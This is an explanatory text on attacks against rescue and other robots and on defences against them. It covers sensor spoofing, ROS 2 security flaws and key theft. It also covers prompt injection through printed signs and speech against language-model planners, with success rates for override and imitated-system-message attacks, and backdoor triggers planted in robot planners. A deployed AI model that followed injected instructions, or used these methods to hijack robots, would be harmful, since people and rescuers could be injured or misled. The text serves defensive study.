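Crashing a drone with sound is easier than steering it. A plain tone makes a gyroscope's reading swing between left and right, which disables the sensor but gives the attacker no control over direction, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). Later researchers learned to control the output of accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. Others attacked sensor fusion, the software that combines readings from gyroscopes, accelerometers and compasses, according to *Light Commands* (2020). Sensor fusion is therefore not a complete defence, because one sound can disturb several of the sensors.

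The newest attack targets a drone's camera rather than its flight. The camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses its own motion sensors to hold the picture steady. *Banshee* (2026) demonstrates on a commercial drone that sound can push the gimbal off target in a chosen direction, in real time, so that the tracking software loses the person it is following or switches to someone else. A police drone could follow the wrong person while flying normally, and a residual test on its position would not detect the attack.

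### False and erased lidar returns

A lidar measures distance by sending out short pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. Light travels to a wall 10 metres away and back in about 67 billionths of a second. The robot turns these measurements into a cloud of points. An attacker can add false points by sending pulses at the sensor, which cannot distinguish them from reflections. They can also interfere with the scan so that the points from a real object disappear.

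Erasing an object is the more dangerous attack for a moving robot. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the Physical Removal Attack, which uses laser interference to hide a real obstacle from a car's lidar. Yulong Cao and colleagues, who published the attack in 2023, removed 90% of an obstacle's lidar points with a success rate of 92.7% in tests with a moving vehicle. If a car gives its lidar more weight than its other sensors, it can fail to detect the object, plan a route through it and hit it, according to *SoK* (2025), an overview of sensor attacks on self-driving cars.

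The newest work, *ATLAS* (2026), is a benchmark that tries to measure such attacks on a larger scale. It simulates a roadside attacker who can add or remove points without access to the car's software. It builds on earlier findings that an attacker can inject thousands of points into a single frame, enough to form the shape of an object.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that an attacker can use ordinary mirrors, without a laser, to make objects appear or vanish in lidar data. A common defence compares lidar with the camera and flags as suspicious any object that only one of them detects. A mirror can cause such a mismatch by producing a believable lidar object that the camera does not show, but the two sensors also disagree for harmless reasons.

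Nearly all of this research concerns cars. Reaching a robot deep inside a building with a laser would be difficult, because the attacker needs a clear line to the sensor. A robot at the entrance is more exposed. Lidar also matters more to a robot indoors, where it replaces satellite positioning. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes an attack on position-finding itself, so a robot could get lost as well as bump into things. (Images that fool a trained detector are a separate problem, since there the sensor reports correctly and the detector misreads the scene.)

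### Signed satellite signals

The most direct defence against false satellite signals is to authenticate the real ones. Civilian GPS did not offer this in 2012. Shepard and colleagues described two ways to add it, by digitally signing either the data that a satellite sends or the code that a receiver uses to time the signal. Proposals at the time left up to five minutes between checks on each satellite, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres per second to travel 3 kilometres.

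Galileo, the EU's satellite system, introduced anti-spoofing technology in July 2025, which Daily Mare's *GPS disruptions* mentions among Europe's countermeasures. To authenticate its data, a satellite adds a tag to each message, much as a tablet can to its commands, but publishes the secret key a little later. The receiver stores the message and tag, then checks them against the key when it arrives. An attacker can also make valid tags once the key is published, but by then the receiver no longer accepts tags made with it. The receiver therefore needs a roughly correct clock, which has to be checked if the robot has been in storage for months.

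An attacker can still record genuine signals and retransmit them from somewhere else, an attack called meaconing. FFI's *Jamming* explains that nearby receivers then all compute the position of the attacker's antenna. The retransmitted data is authentic, so the signal's authentication tag passes the check. Signing the timing code makes meaconing harder than signing only the data does.

A robot can also lose the protection of signed signals if it accepts unsigned ones whenever the signed ones disappear, because an attacker can then bypass the signature check by jamming. One theory about the US drone that Iran claimed to have hijacked is that the attackers jammed the encrypted military signals and then spoofed the civilian ones, which the drone may have been using as a backup. Shepard and colleagues consider Iran's account highly questionable, but the weakness is plausible.

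### Shielding and redundant sensors

Real satellite signals come from above, and most jammers are on the ground. A metal plate under a drone's antenna weakens signals from below, which helps if the attacker is in the street. It would have helped less in the Texas test, where the transmitter was on a hilltop and the drone was over a basin. An array of several antennas can measure the direction each signal comes from. This can reveal false signals from a single transmitter, because they all arrive from the same direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky. The extra antennas add cost and weight.

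Designers can enclose gyroscopes in sound-absorbing material. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) cites experiments with microfibre cloth and specially structured materials. The padding must let heat out and hold the sensor steady. Shielding gives little protection to a lidar, which has to let in laser light to work.

Redundancy means measuring the same thing in several ways, so that the robot can discount a false reading. With three sensors, the robot can take the median, or middle, reading. Suppose the robot's distance from a door is 12.1 metres according to its track sensors, 12.3 metres according to lidar, and 47 metres according to a spoofed satellite receiver. The median is 12.3 metres, whereas the false reading pulls the average up to 23.8 metres, which is badly wrong.

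This works whatever value the attacker chooses. If a and b are the honest readings and f is the false one:

min(a, b) ≤ median(a, b, f) ≤ max(a, b)

The median of three sensor readings stays within the range of the two honest ones even if an attacker controls the third. If the false reading is above both honest readings, the median is the larger honest one, and if it is below both, the median is the smaller. If it is between them, the median is the false reading itself. Tolerating two false readings takes five sensors.

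The guarantee depends on the sensors being independent. Three satellite receivers on one robot all receive the same false signal, so they count as only one sensor, while adding more parts that can fail. Dependence can also be harder to spot. Hunt reports that false GPS signals in an airliner can spread to its clocks and weather radar, because those systems use GPS too. The Hornet Mini had an altimeter that false radio signals could not affect, but it still let GPS influence its height. A designer has to trace where each sensor gets its data before counting it as independent.

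### Smoke, dust and concrete

Smoke and dust disable cameras and lidar at the same time, because both need light to pass through the air. Outside, a robot can reject a false satellite position when most of its other sensors disagree with it. In a smoke-filled hall, it may have only the movement measured by its tracks to compare with the satellite position, and if the two disagree, it cannot use a majority vote to tell which is wrong. Radar works better in smoke, though its picture is coarser, so it is a more useful third sensor in a fire than a second camera.

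Dust also resembles an attack. Particles close to the lidar reflect some pulses and create points where there is no object, and thick dust blocks other pulses, so real walls disappear from the scan. Broken glass and standing water can act like the deliberately placed mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving*. A robot that flags every such disagreement will raise alarms throughout the search, but if the crew loosens the limits, a real attack becomes easier to miss.

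A collapsed building blocks satellite signals, which protects a robot from spoofing while it is inside. But the robot's tracks slip on rubble and its position error grows. Suppose it comes out after a long search with a typical error of 20 metres instead of 1.3. The limit for the residual test is now about 52 metres, so a false position 40 metres away passes. K has also risen from about 0.2 to 0.98, so the robot moves its position estimate nearly all the way to the false position in a single step.

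The robot is therefore easiest to mislead in the seconds after it leaves the building. The crew can reduce this risk by recording the doorway's position before the search and resetting the robot's position estimate to it on the way out. If the first satellite readings then disagree with the recorded position, the robot should keep navigating by its tracks and lidar and tell the operator why. Once the tracks and lidar are unreliable as well, the robot needs a fallback that does not depend on knowing where it is.

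## Signs and speech that redirect robots run by learned models

Even when every sensor works correctly, a learned component still has to interpret the readings. If that component is a language model, an attacker may be able to redirect the robot with a printed sign or a spoken sentence. An attacker may also be able to make a person detector miss someone in plain view.

### From a picture to a plan

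A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Suppose the fire brigade replaces the example robot's route planner with such a model, so that the operator can say "search the rooms on the left" instead of tapping a map.

The robot first turns the spoken request into text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Its vision encoder does the same with the camera picture. A language model then processes all the numbers together and writes an answer, one token at a time. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the process as:

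y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the picture and p is the text prompt, which contains the request and the developer's standing instructions. The functions f_v and f_t convert the picture and the prompt into numbers, f_l is the language model, and y is the answer.

A learned model that runs a robot turns a request into a plan. In an example from Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, a request to cut up an apple becomes six steps, from finding the apple to cutting it. Ordinary software then turns each step into movements.

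These robots are vulnerable because the same language model processes the operator's words and the camera's images. Writing on a wall reaches the model in much the same form as a request from the tablet. The model has learned both to read signs and to follow written requests, and its input contains no proof of who wrote the words. A message authentication code can show that a request came from the brigade's tablet, but it doesn't cover what the camera sees.

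Prompt injection exploits this gap. The attacker needs only something the robot can see or hear, such as the spoken sentence that Qu and colleagues used on a Unitree humanoid. Jailbreaking is a related problem in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that researchers demonstrated this on three robot systems.

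### CHAI: signs that change a robot's decision

Burbano and his co-authors, from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested printed and simulated signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 in three tasks. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose an empty rooftop over a crowded one, a car at a crossing had to wait for pedestrians, and a police drone had to find a particular patrol car.

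To design a sign, the researchers had a language model suggest short phrases and tried each one on the target model. A search program then looked for the combination of phrase and colours that worked best across several pictures. The researchers tested the signs on pictures not used in the design. In the table, the first figure is how often the model gave the attacker's intended answer without the sign, and the second is how often it did so with the sign.

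| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Finding a car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |

InternVL2.5 looks harder to mislead than GPT-4o, but it was also wrong much more often without any attack. In the driving task, the sign added only 18 percentage points to an error rate that was already a third. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the signs transferred better to GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to such signs. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

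UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives a figure of 95.5% for the car search, but the averages in the paper's results never exceed 92.5%.

The researchers also tested landing in a flight simulator, where the drone moved and the light changed. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to a roof full of debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

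In the physical test, another vehicle blocked a small robot car's way in a university corridor, and the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%, in the same order. These rates seem to count decisions on photographs the robot's camera took from different positions and in different light, so they should not be read as crash rates.

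GPT-4o's written reasoning in this test is worrying because the model identified a danger and still chose to move forward. The text mentioned that the car could hit something if it did so, then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe.

A passer-by with a marker pen would probably succeed much less often than these researchers, who knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, and 72.8% when the program also chose the colours. But a criminal with time to prepare could design a sign the same way, and anybody could then put it up. The attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so the crew might not understand a sign they saw.

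Some signs only slow a robot down. Researchers at Michigan Technological University designed text that causes a model to reason at great length before it answers. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* (2026) reports that the largest slowdown was nearly sevenfold, on a model closely related to the one the team used to design the text. Random paragraphs had almost no effect. A robot can limit the damage by asking the operator if the model hasn't answered within a few seconds, though a short limit will also cut off some genuinely hard decisions.

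### RIPA: false instructions by text, speech and lidar

Some robots use one program to read text in an image and pass only the words to a language model. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this arrangement on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2. The robot was supposed to drive to one zone, and the attacker wanted it to drive to another.

He tested three kinds of false instruction on five models, running each combination 100 times. One was an open command to disregard the task, another imitated a message from the system that runs the robot, and the third imitated the markers that separate parts of a model's input. The table shows how often the robot went to the attacker's zone.

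| Model | Open override | Imitated system message | Imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average is 83.5%. Size did not predict resistance, since Gemma-3n, the smallest model, did exactly as badly as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The two models that resisted the open override failed completely on the other two kinds of attack. A brigade that tested only the open override could therefore buy one of these models believing it was safe.

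Dorzhiev set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so 100 runs with the same wording mostly repeat one test. A different wording could give a different result. Repetition did help where the answers varied. DeepSeek-V4-Flash seemed fully vulnerable to the imitated markers after five runs, but the attacks succeeded in only 61% of 100 runs. At a true rate of 61%, five attacks in a row would all succeed about 8% of the time (0.61⁵). Fifteen of the 100 runs timed out, and he counted them as failed attacks.

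For the speech test, he played computer-generated voices to a speech recognition program and sent the resulting text to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs for two of the instructions and in 29 of 30 for the third, even though the program got most of that instruction's words wrong. But he made only one recording of each instruction, and we can't tell from the test how well the attack would work over the noise of generators and shouting.

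The last channel was false lidar data, which the robot's software converted into a written description of its surroundings for the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the description as true in all 90 runs and even stopped when the way ahead was clear. This attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, and someone with that access could drive the motors directly. The runs still show that the model did not check whether the described surroundings made sense. A monitor that compares commands with the model's decisions would not detect the attack, because the commands would be reasonable if the obstacles were real.

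### Separating instructions from observed text

The obvious defence is to filter the text before the planner receives it. Dorzhiev built a two-stage filter. A set of rules blocks any text that names both zones and flags other text with suspicious words or formatting. A second language model then judges the flagged text.

The filter stopped all the known attacks. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised versions, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2%) succeeded. Two versions accounted for all the successes, one working in all 30 attempts and the other in 28. The average therefore understates the risk, because an attacker who finds a version that works will keep using it. Three more versions got past the filter, but the planner did not follow them.

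None of the successful attacks reached the second model, because the rules had passed them as clean. The filter could send all observed text to the second model, but this would take longer, and an injection could also work on that model.

The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but with so few tests, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as 14%. Each command also named only one zone. A fire officer might well want to send a robot from one zone to another, and the filter would block that command if it went through the same check.

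A stricter design keeps all observed text away from the planner. One component uses the picture to fill in a fixed form with entries such as "door", "stairs", "person" and "distance". The planner receives only the form, which has no space for a sentence. Neither of the two studies tested this design. It should stop the planner from following instructions written on a sign, but a sign could still cause a false entry. In the CHAI car search, the tracker at first confirmed neither of two cars as a Santa Cruz patrol car. When the researchers added the department's name to a picture of the civilian car, the tracker identified it as the patrol car.

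Rescue robots also have good reason to read text around them. A note in a window may give the number of people inside, and search teams leave marks on buildings they have checked. Burbano and colleagues argue that blocking all text would remove much of the benefit of using these models. They add that accepting only authenticated instructions works in a household but not in a disaster zone, where strangers without credentials may have to direct the robot.

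A reasonable compromise is for the robot to send a picture of any writing to the operator, who decides what it means and replies with an authenticated command. This takes the operator's time and requires a working link. While the link is down, the robot should continue its existing task and save the picture to send later.

### Patterns that hide a person

An attacker can fool the example robot's person detector even though it does not follow instructions. The detector gives parts of the picture a score between 0 and 1 and marks a person wherever the score passes a threshold. An attacker can design a pattern that hides people by running a program that makes small changes to the pattern and keeps those that lower the score. Someone can then print the pattern on clothing or a sheet.

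Many detectors compute the score from a total amount of evidence z:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a person standing in the open has z = 3, which gives a score of 0.95. A survivor covered in dust has z = 1 and a score of 0.73. A pattern that lowers z by 2 reduces the first score to 0.73, so the detector still finds that person, but it reduces the survivor's score to 0.27, so the detector misses them. These numbers are invented, but in general a weaker pattern is enough to hide people who are already hard to see.

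A suspect hiding from a police drone has an obvious reason to wear such a pattern. In a collapsed building, an attacker would have to get close to the survivor to place one, so a misleading sign is the more likely threat there.

Patterns are also sensitive to the viewing angle. Burbano and colleagues note that pattern size and camera perspective limit this kind of attack on robots that plan in text. Their own signs had a similar problem, as those designed for a single view of a roof worked 84% of the time on that view and 48% on new ones.

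Looking from several directions is therefore a simple defence. If a pattern hides a person in 90% of pictures and the pictures are independent, the chance that it works in all of 30 pictures is about 4% (0.9³⁰). Thirty video frames taken within one second are nearly identical and count for little more than one, so the robot has to move, which it may not be able to do in a narrow gap.

### Poisoned training data and altered models

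An attacker who can influence a detector's training data can plant a weakness during training instead of designing a pattern to fool the finished detector. Suppose a supplier collects 20,000 pictures of people in rubble, and an attacker contributes 200 in which everyone wears an orange armband and no one is labeled as a person. The detector may learn to treat anyone wearing the armband as background. It will still do well on ordinary test pictures, because none of them contains the armband.

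The same trick works on a language model that plans for a robot. At a robotics conference in 2026, a team from Binghamton University in New York presented MuTRAP, an attack that plants a hidden trigger word in such a model. Their mobile robot "cut" plastic fruit normally until the trigger appeared in a request, then turned to a plastic hand instead. The demonstration was staged, but an attacker could realistically plant a trigger this way. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one that someone else trained.

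The team also built PROTEA, a language model that checks a plan one step at a time while keeping track of the earlier steps. Throwing away a box is harmless, for example, unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA was "reasonably accurate", which is too vague for a brigade to rely on.

A supplier can reduce the risk by recording where each training picture came from and having a second person check a random sample. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are poisoned, the chance falls to 26%. The reviewer also has to realise that a missing label is deliberate, although careless labelling looks the same.

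The manufacturer should sign the finished model file, as it does firmware. This prevents someone from replacing the file later, but a model that learned from poisoned data will still have a valid signature. Before accepting a new version, the brigade can test it on its own private pictures, including some of volunteers covered in dust. That would catch a general decline in quality, though probably not a trigger that nobody thought to include in the pictures.

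### Cross-checking the camera

A thermal camera measures heat, so a pattern that fools an ordinary camera with its printed colours may have no effect on it. Suppose the ordinary camera's detector misses 20% of people and the thermal camera's detector misses 30%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person 6% of the time. If a pattern completely defeats the ordinary camera, the robot must rely on the thermal camera alone and misses 30% of people.

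Using two cameras works only if the robot takes a closer look whenever either one detects a person. If both must agree, the robot misses 44% of people even without an attack, and everyone who wears the pattern. Accepting a detection from either camera also produces more false alarms. If the cameras wrongly report a person in 5% and 10% of empty rooms, at least one will do so in about 14.5%.

The cameras can also fail together. A slab of concrete hides a person from both. On a hot day or near a fire, the surroundings may be as warm as skin, and a foil rescue blanket can make the person inside it look cold to the thermal camera. A printed blanket made of the right material could therefore defeat both cameras.

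Some radars can detect the small chest movements of a breathing person, even through rubble. Radar is a good addition to a camera because the two fail for different reasons. But metal blocks radar, and the robot may have to stand still so that its own movement does not mask the breathing.

These comparisons should run in ordinary software with fixed rules. In the false lidar test, the language model accepted an implausible description every time, so it is unsafe to assume a planner will notice when two sensors disagree.

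### A fixed filter on actions

Since the planner may follow a false instruction, another program should check its plan before the robot moves. MPost's *Google And Boston Dynamics Integrate Gemini Robotics Models Into Spot* describes a basic version on Spot, where Google's Gemini model can choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as navigating, taking pictures and grasping.

A list alone is not enough. Dorzhiev's simulated robot could also choose only from a few actions, but going to the wrong zone was one of them. The filter has to check where, how fast and in what circumstances the robot will carry out an action. For the example robot, the rules could be:

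- Stay inside the search area that the operator has drawn on the map.
- Drive no faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- Stop one metre from anyone the robot detects.
- Never switch off the camera, delete video or change security settings.

The filter must not take signs or speech as input, because an attacker could then use them to influence the filter as well as the planner. It also needs a reliable estimate of the robot's position, which false satellite or lidar data can make wrong.

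Suppose the operator asks the robot to search the four rooms on the left of the corridor. Somebody has taped a sign beside the first door claiming that the search has moved to the street behind the building. The planner follows the sign and proposes a route through the back exit. The filter rejects the route because it ends outside the search area. The robot stops, and the operator receives a picture of the sign and the rejected route.

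The filter will sometimes stop the robot from responding to a genuine sign or voice, such as a voice from the flat next door. The operator can then extend the area with one authenticated command. Without a link to the operator, nobody can extend the area, and a fallback controller has to decide what the robot does next.

### When the robot reports "no survivors here"

A different sign, with a message that another team has already searched the first room, could do more harm without triggering the filter. If the planner accepts the message as true, the robot takes a brief look through the door, marks the room as searched and drives on to the second. Each movement is slow, permitted and inside the search area. The tablet then shows "no survivors here", so rescuers don't help a person under the far wall.

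A false mark could fool a firefighter too, but a firefighter can ask over the radio who searched the room, whereas a robot's operator may not even know there was a mark.

The search result therefore needs a check of its own, starting with how much of the room the robot examined. Let p be the chance, before the search, that somebody is in the room, and d the chance that the search would find them. If the robot finds nobody, the chance that somebody is still there is:

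p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20% and a survivor is equally likely to be anywhere in the room. With the detection rates from the camera example:

| What the robot did | d | Chance that somebody is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed a tenth of the room, then left | 8% | 18.7% |
| Viewed the whole room with the ordinary camera | 80% | 4.8% |
| Viewed it all with both cameras | 94% | 1.5% |
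| The same, but a pattern defeated the ordinary camera | 70% | 7.0% |

The robot could report "no survivors here" in all four cases. In the first, the search has barely changed the odds that someone is in the room, so a commander who crossed it off the list would be making a serious mistake.

Ordinary software can use the camera's direction and the lidar map to calculate how much of the room the camera saw. The planner must not be able to change the result. The tablet could then show "10% viewed, nobody detected" and keep the room on the search list. A false map could still make the calculation wrong, and someone may be buried beneath an area the camera has seen.

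A person should also look at the pictures before anyone crosses a room off, as rescuers did in La Guaira. The example robot could send four still pictures of each room, without the detector's markings, so that the operator does not look only at the places the detector picked out. At five seconds a picture, 20 rooms would take less than seven minutes. Four pictures can easily miss a hand between two slabs, so if there is any other reason to think someone is inside, the team should send a dog or a listening device as well. If the link is too weak to send pictures, the robot can store them, and the room stays on the list as unconfirmed.

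## ROS 2: giving each software component an identity and permissions

A program can bypass a filter on the planner's actions if it can send speed commands straight to the motors. On a robot that runs ROS 2 without its security extension, SROS2, almost any program on the network can do that. SROS2 gives programs identities and lets the robot's owner decide which messages each may send and receive.

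### Topics, publishers and subscribers

Programs in ROS 2 exchange messages through topics, which are named streams of one kind of data. The example robot's camera program publishes pictures to a topic called "images", and the person detector subscribes to it. Publishing does not depend on which programs subscribe, so the brigade can add a second detector without changing the camera program.

In the original Robot Operating System, every program depended on one central program, so the whole robot failed if that program did. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, explain that DDS, the messaging layer in ROS 2, removed this weak point by letting programs find each other directly. But by default, a stranger's laptop on the robot's Wi-Fi can join in the same way. It can view the robot's camera images, because the messages are unencrypted, and send speed commands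 to its tracks.

ROS 2 also allows several publishers on one topic. If the robot's own software sends 10 speed commands a second and an intruder sends 100, about 91% of the commands that reach the motors come from the intruder.

### The open topic in the Unitree Go2

GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of flaws, describes CVE-2026-27509. On the affected robots, one topic did not authenticate publishers or check whether they were allowed to publish, so anyone on the same network could send a message containing code to that topic. As in Laflamme's attack through the phone app, the robot tied the code to a key on the handheld controller and ran it with root rights when the operator pressed that key. The code remained tied to the key after the robot restarted.

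The flaw affects firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and version 1.1.11 on the EDU model. Its severity score is 8.5 out of 10. The score would be higher if the attack did not require the operator to act, but operators press keys constantly during a search. The entry, last updated in May 2026, does not list a version that fixes the flaw.

SROS2 would have blocked the unknown sender's message, but the robot would still have had a topic that accepts code and runs it with full privileges. Any program allowed to publish there could take over the robot, so a rescue robot should not have such a topic.

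### How SROS2 works

SROS2 switches on security functions that are already part of DDS. *SROS2* (2022), a paper that Mayoral-Vilches co-wrote, describes tools that automate much of the work. For the example robot, the brigade would take five steps:

1. Create a certificate authority, which is a private key for signing documents and a certificate that lets others check the signatures.
2. Divide the programs into enclaves. The programs in an enclave share one identity and one set of permissions. Each enclave gets its own key pair and a certificate that the authority has signed.
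3. Write a permission file for each enclave, listing the topics it may publish or subscribe to, and have the authority sign it.
4. Sign a governance file with rules for the whole network, such as whether a program without a certificate may join.
5. Copy each enclave's files to the robot, and keep the authority's private key somewhere else.

When two programs start to communicate, they check each other's certificates and permission files and agree on a session key, much as the tablet and robot do on a secure operator link. The sender then encrypts each message with AES-GCM, a standard method that also adds an authentication tag.

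The fifth step is easy to get wrong. According to *Understanding the security keystore*, part of the official ROS documentation, the tools store the authority's private key in the same main folder as the other security files. If a technician copies the whole folder to the robot, anyone who retrieves the robot from the rubble can use that key to create valid identities.

### A permission table for the example robot

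So far, the example robot's planner has sent speeds directly to the motor controllers. Suppose the designers divide this job so that the planner only chooses a route. A separate program, the motion controller, turns the route into track speeds, and a small motor driver program passes them to the hardware.

| Program | May publish | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images | Nothing |
| Lidar | Scans | Nothing |
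| Person detector | Detections | Images |
| Operator link | Search requests, stop commands | Images, detections, track movement |
| Planner | Routes | Search requests, scans, track movement |
| Motion controller | Track speeds | Routes, search requests, stop commands, scans, detections, track movement |
| Motor driver | Track movement | Track speeds |

Seven programs and eight topics make 112 possible permissions, 56 to publish and 56 to subscribe. Without SROS2, every program has all of them. The table grants only 22, following the principle of least privilege. Under these permissions, every movement has to pass through the motion controller, which makes that program a natural place for the fixed action filter.

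An attacker who takes over the camera program through a bug in its code can see and change the pictures, but the motor driver rejects any track speeds sent from the camera's enclave. An attacker who takes over the person detector can't read the search requests to learn where the team is going next. A laptop without a certificate can't join the ROS 2 network, and a message altered in transit fails its integrity check.

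Much of this protection depends on how the brigade groups components into enclaves. If a technician puts the person detector and the motion controller in the same enclave to save time, the detector gains permission to command the motors.

The tools can also derive permissions by observing a running robot. This saves work, but the permissions cover only what the programs did during the recording. If nobody pressed the stop button, the tool may leave out the permission for stop commands, and the robot would then not respond to the button in an emergency. Someone still has to check the permissions against a table like the one above.

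Permissions do not prevent flooding attacks. They also do not help once an attacker controls the operating system, because the security files and keys are stored there.

### A permitted program that lies

SROS2 checks who is publishing to a topic, but it can't check whether the message is true. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft list of dangers and remedies, gives the example of a robot that follows a person using another company's object tracker. The robot moves at a speed proportional to the distance that the tracker reports, so a malicious tracker can make it speed up and hit the person by reporting that they are far away.

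Suppose the robot's speed in metres per second is set to half its distance in metres from a person. At one metre, it should move at 0.5 metres per second. If the tracker wrongly reports 10 metres, the speed becomes 5 metres per second. The message still passes every check because the tracker has a genuine certificate and permission to report distances.

The remedy is for each program to check the data it receives. The motion controller can cap the robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second whatever the tracker reports, and it can compare the reported distance with the lidar scan. Some false data is harder to catch, such as a detector's report that an occupied room is empty.

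A program can also pass on false data through no fault of its programmer. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed on a robot arm running secured ROS 2 that if an attacker falsifies data before SROS2 protects it, other programs accept it as genuine. They propose that a secure chip at the sensor sign each reading, together with a counter, as it is taken. Software that later handles the data could then not alter a reading or replay an old one undetected, but the chip would also sign false readings caused by a laser or a fake satellite signal.

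An intrusion prevention system adds a check while the robot is running by blocking activity that breaks a set of rules. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention RIPS, which Soriano-Salvador and colleagues designed for ROS 2. On the example robot, such a system could block a speed above the limit or raise an alarm when a second publisher of track speeds appears. Its rules would need as much testing as the permission table, because a wrong rule can block genuine commands.

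### The 2022 analysis of SROS2

Deng and colleagues looked for flaws in SROS2 itself. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so they first narrowed its communication software down to 23 key functions and built a formal model of how these interact. They then used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible states for any that break a rule. One rule, for example, was that a program's right to publish must always match what the owner has decided. They found four flaws:

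- A robot that keeps an old permission file can load it again after the owner has replaced it, because the old signature is still valid.
- A running program keeps its old permissions until it restarts, so a malicious robot can refuse to restart it.
- Default settings signed some traffic without encrypting it, which let an eavesdropper work out which programs were exchanging data.
- Permission files in official example projects also listed other programs' permissions, in readable text.

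The analysis assumes that the attacker already controls one robot in a team. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its permission to operate doors in areas it had finished cleaning, and closed them on other robots. In a test with three real wheeled robots, false position reports led the control station to plan a bad route for another robot. That robot hit walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off, and stopped working when obstacle avoidance was on. The researchers repeated each attack 100 times, according to the study's companion site, *secure sros2*.

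For rescue teams, the first two flaws matter most. When a borrowed robot leaves a joint operation, the host brigade may believe it has withdrawn the robot's access, but the robot may still have the old file. Permission files valid for only one deployment would reduce this risk. After any change, the crew should also restart the affected programs, which means waiting until the robots are out of the building.

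It is unclear how much the ROS 2 developers have fixed. The paper's summary states that the latest version of SROS2 included the suggested remedy. Its later pages, however, state only that a test version included instructions for revoking certificates by hand, and that no complete automatic solution existed. Patches for the unencrypted traffic were available, but the main version did not include them. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still cited the study as evidence of SROS2's limits and did not name a version that fixes the flaws. The fourth flaw is the easiest for a brigade to deal with, since it can write permission files that grant each program only the access it needs.

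### Stealing the keys through the supply chain

A permission table protects a system only if the keys behind it stay secret. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the software that creates the keys is malicious. They altered a copy of the SROS2 tools so that it worked normally but also sent every new key to the attacker.

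The researchers attacked a small self-driving car that followed a route with four stop signs. The attacker's computer could not even list the car's protected topics without the keys, but with them it joined as a genuine member and published false messages. In separate trials, the car braked on a clear road, accelerated until it crashed, turned off its route, stopped too early and drove past a stop sign. The researchers describe one trial of each kind, so the results show these effects are possible but not how reliably an attacker could produce them.

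If an attacker steals only the camera program's key, the permission table still limits them to publishing pictures. In this attack, the altered tools took all the keys as the owner created them, so the attacker could pose as any program. If those keys include the authority's private key, the attacker can also create new identities. The authority's certificate is valid for ten years by default, and if nobody notices the theft, the attacker could keep using the key until it expires.

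Replacing everything is a lot of work. With seven enclaves on each of ten robots and separate keys for each robot, the brigade would have to create a new authority, then issue 70 certificates and 70 permission files.

Updating SROS2 alone cannot solve this problem, because the attacker replaces SROS2's own tools. Sakib and colleagues recommend signed software, checks of each package against a trusted list, and reproducible builds, which let different people build identical programs from the same source code and notice any unexplained difference. They also recommend that programs reject messages with physically implausible values. Signatures are not a complete guarantee. In 2019, attackers got into the system that builds official ROS packages, and its maintainers had to replace their signing key quickly.

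A simple extra precaution is to create the keys on a computer that never connects to a network, because the altered tools in the experiment needed a connection to send the keys to the attacker. Brigades and manufacturers should also be careful about where they get their software. Shen and colleagues counted 74.7 million downloads of ROS-related software containers (ready-made packages of programs and settings). About a tenth were from publishers outside the main verified ones. Most of those publishers are probably harmless, but few users could identify a harmful one.

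Another possible weakness is that the default SROS2 setup, according to its documentation, uses the same authority key for identities and permissions. Sakib and colleagues cite earlier research that found this can let a program approve its own permission file. Using two separate authorities would avoid this.

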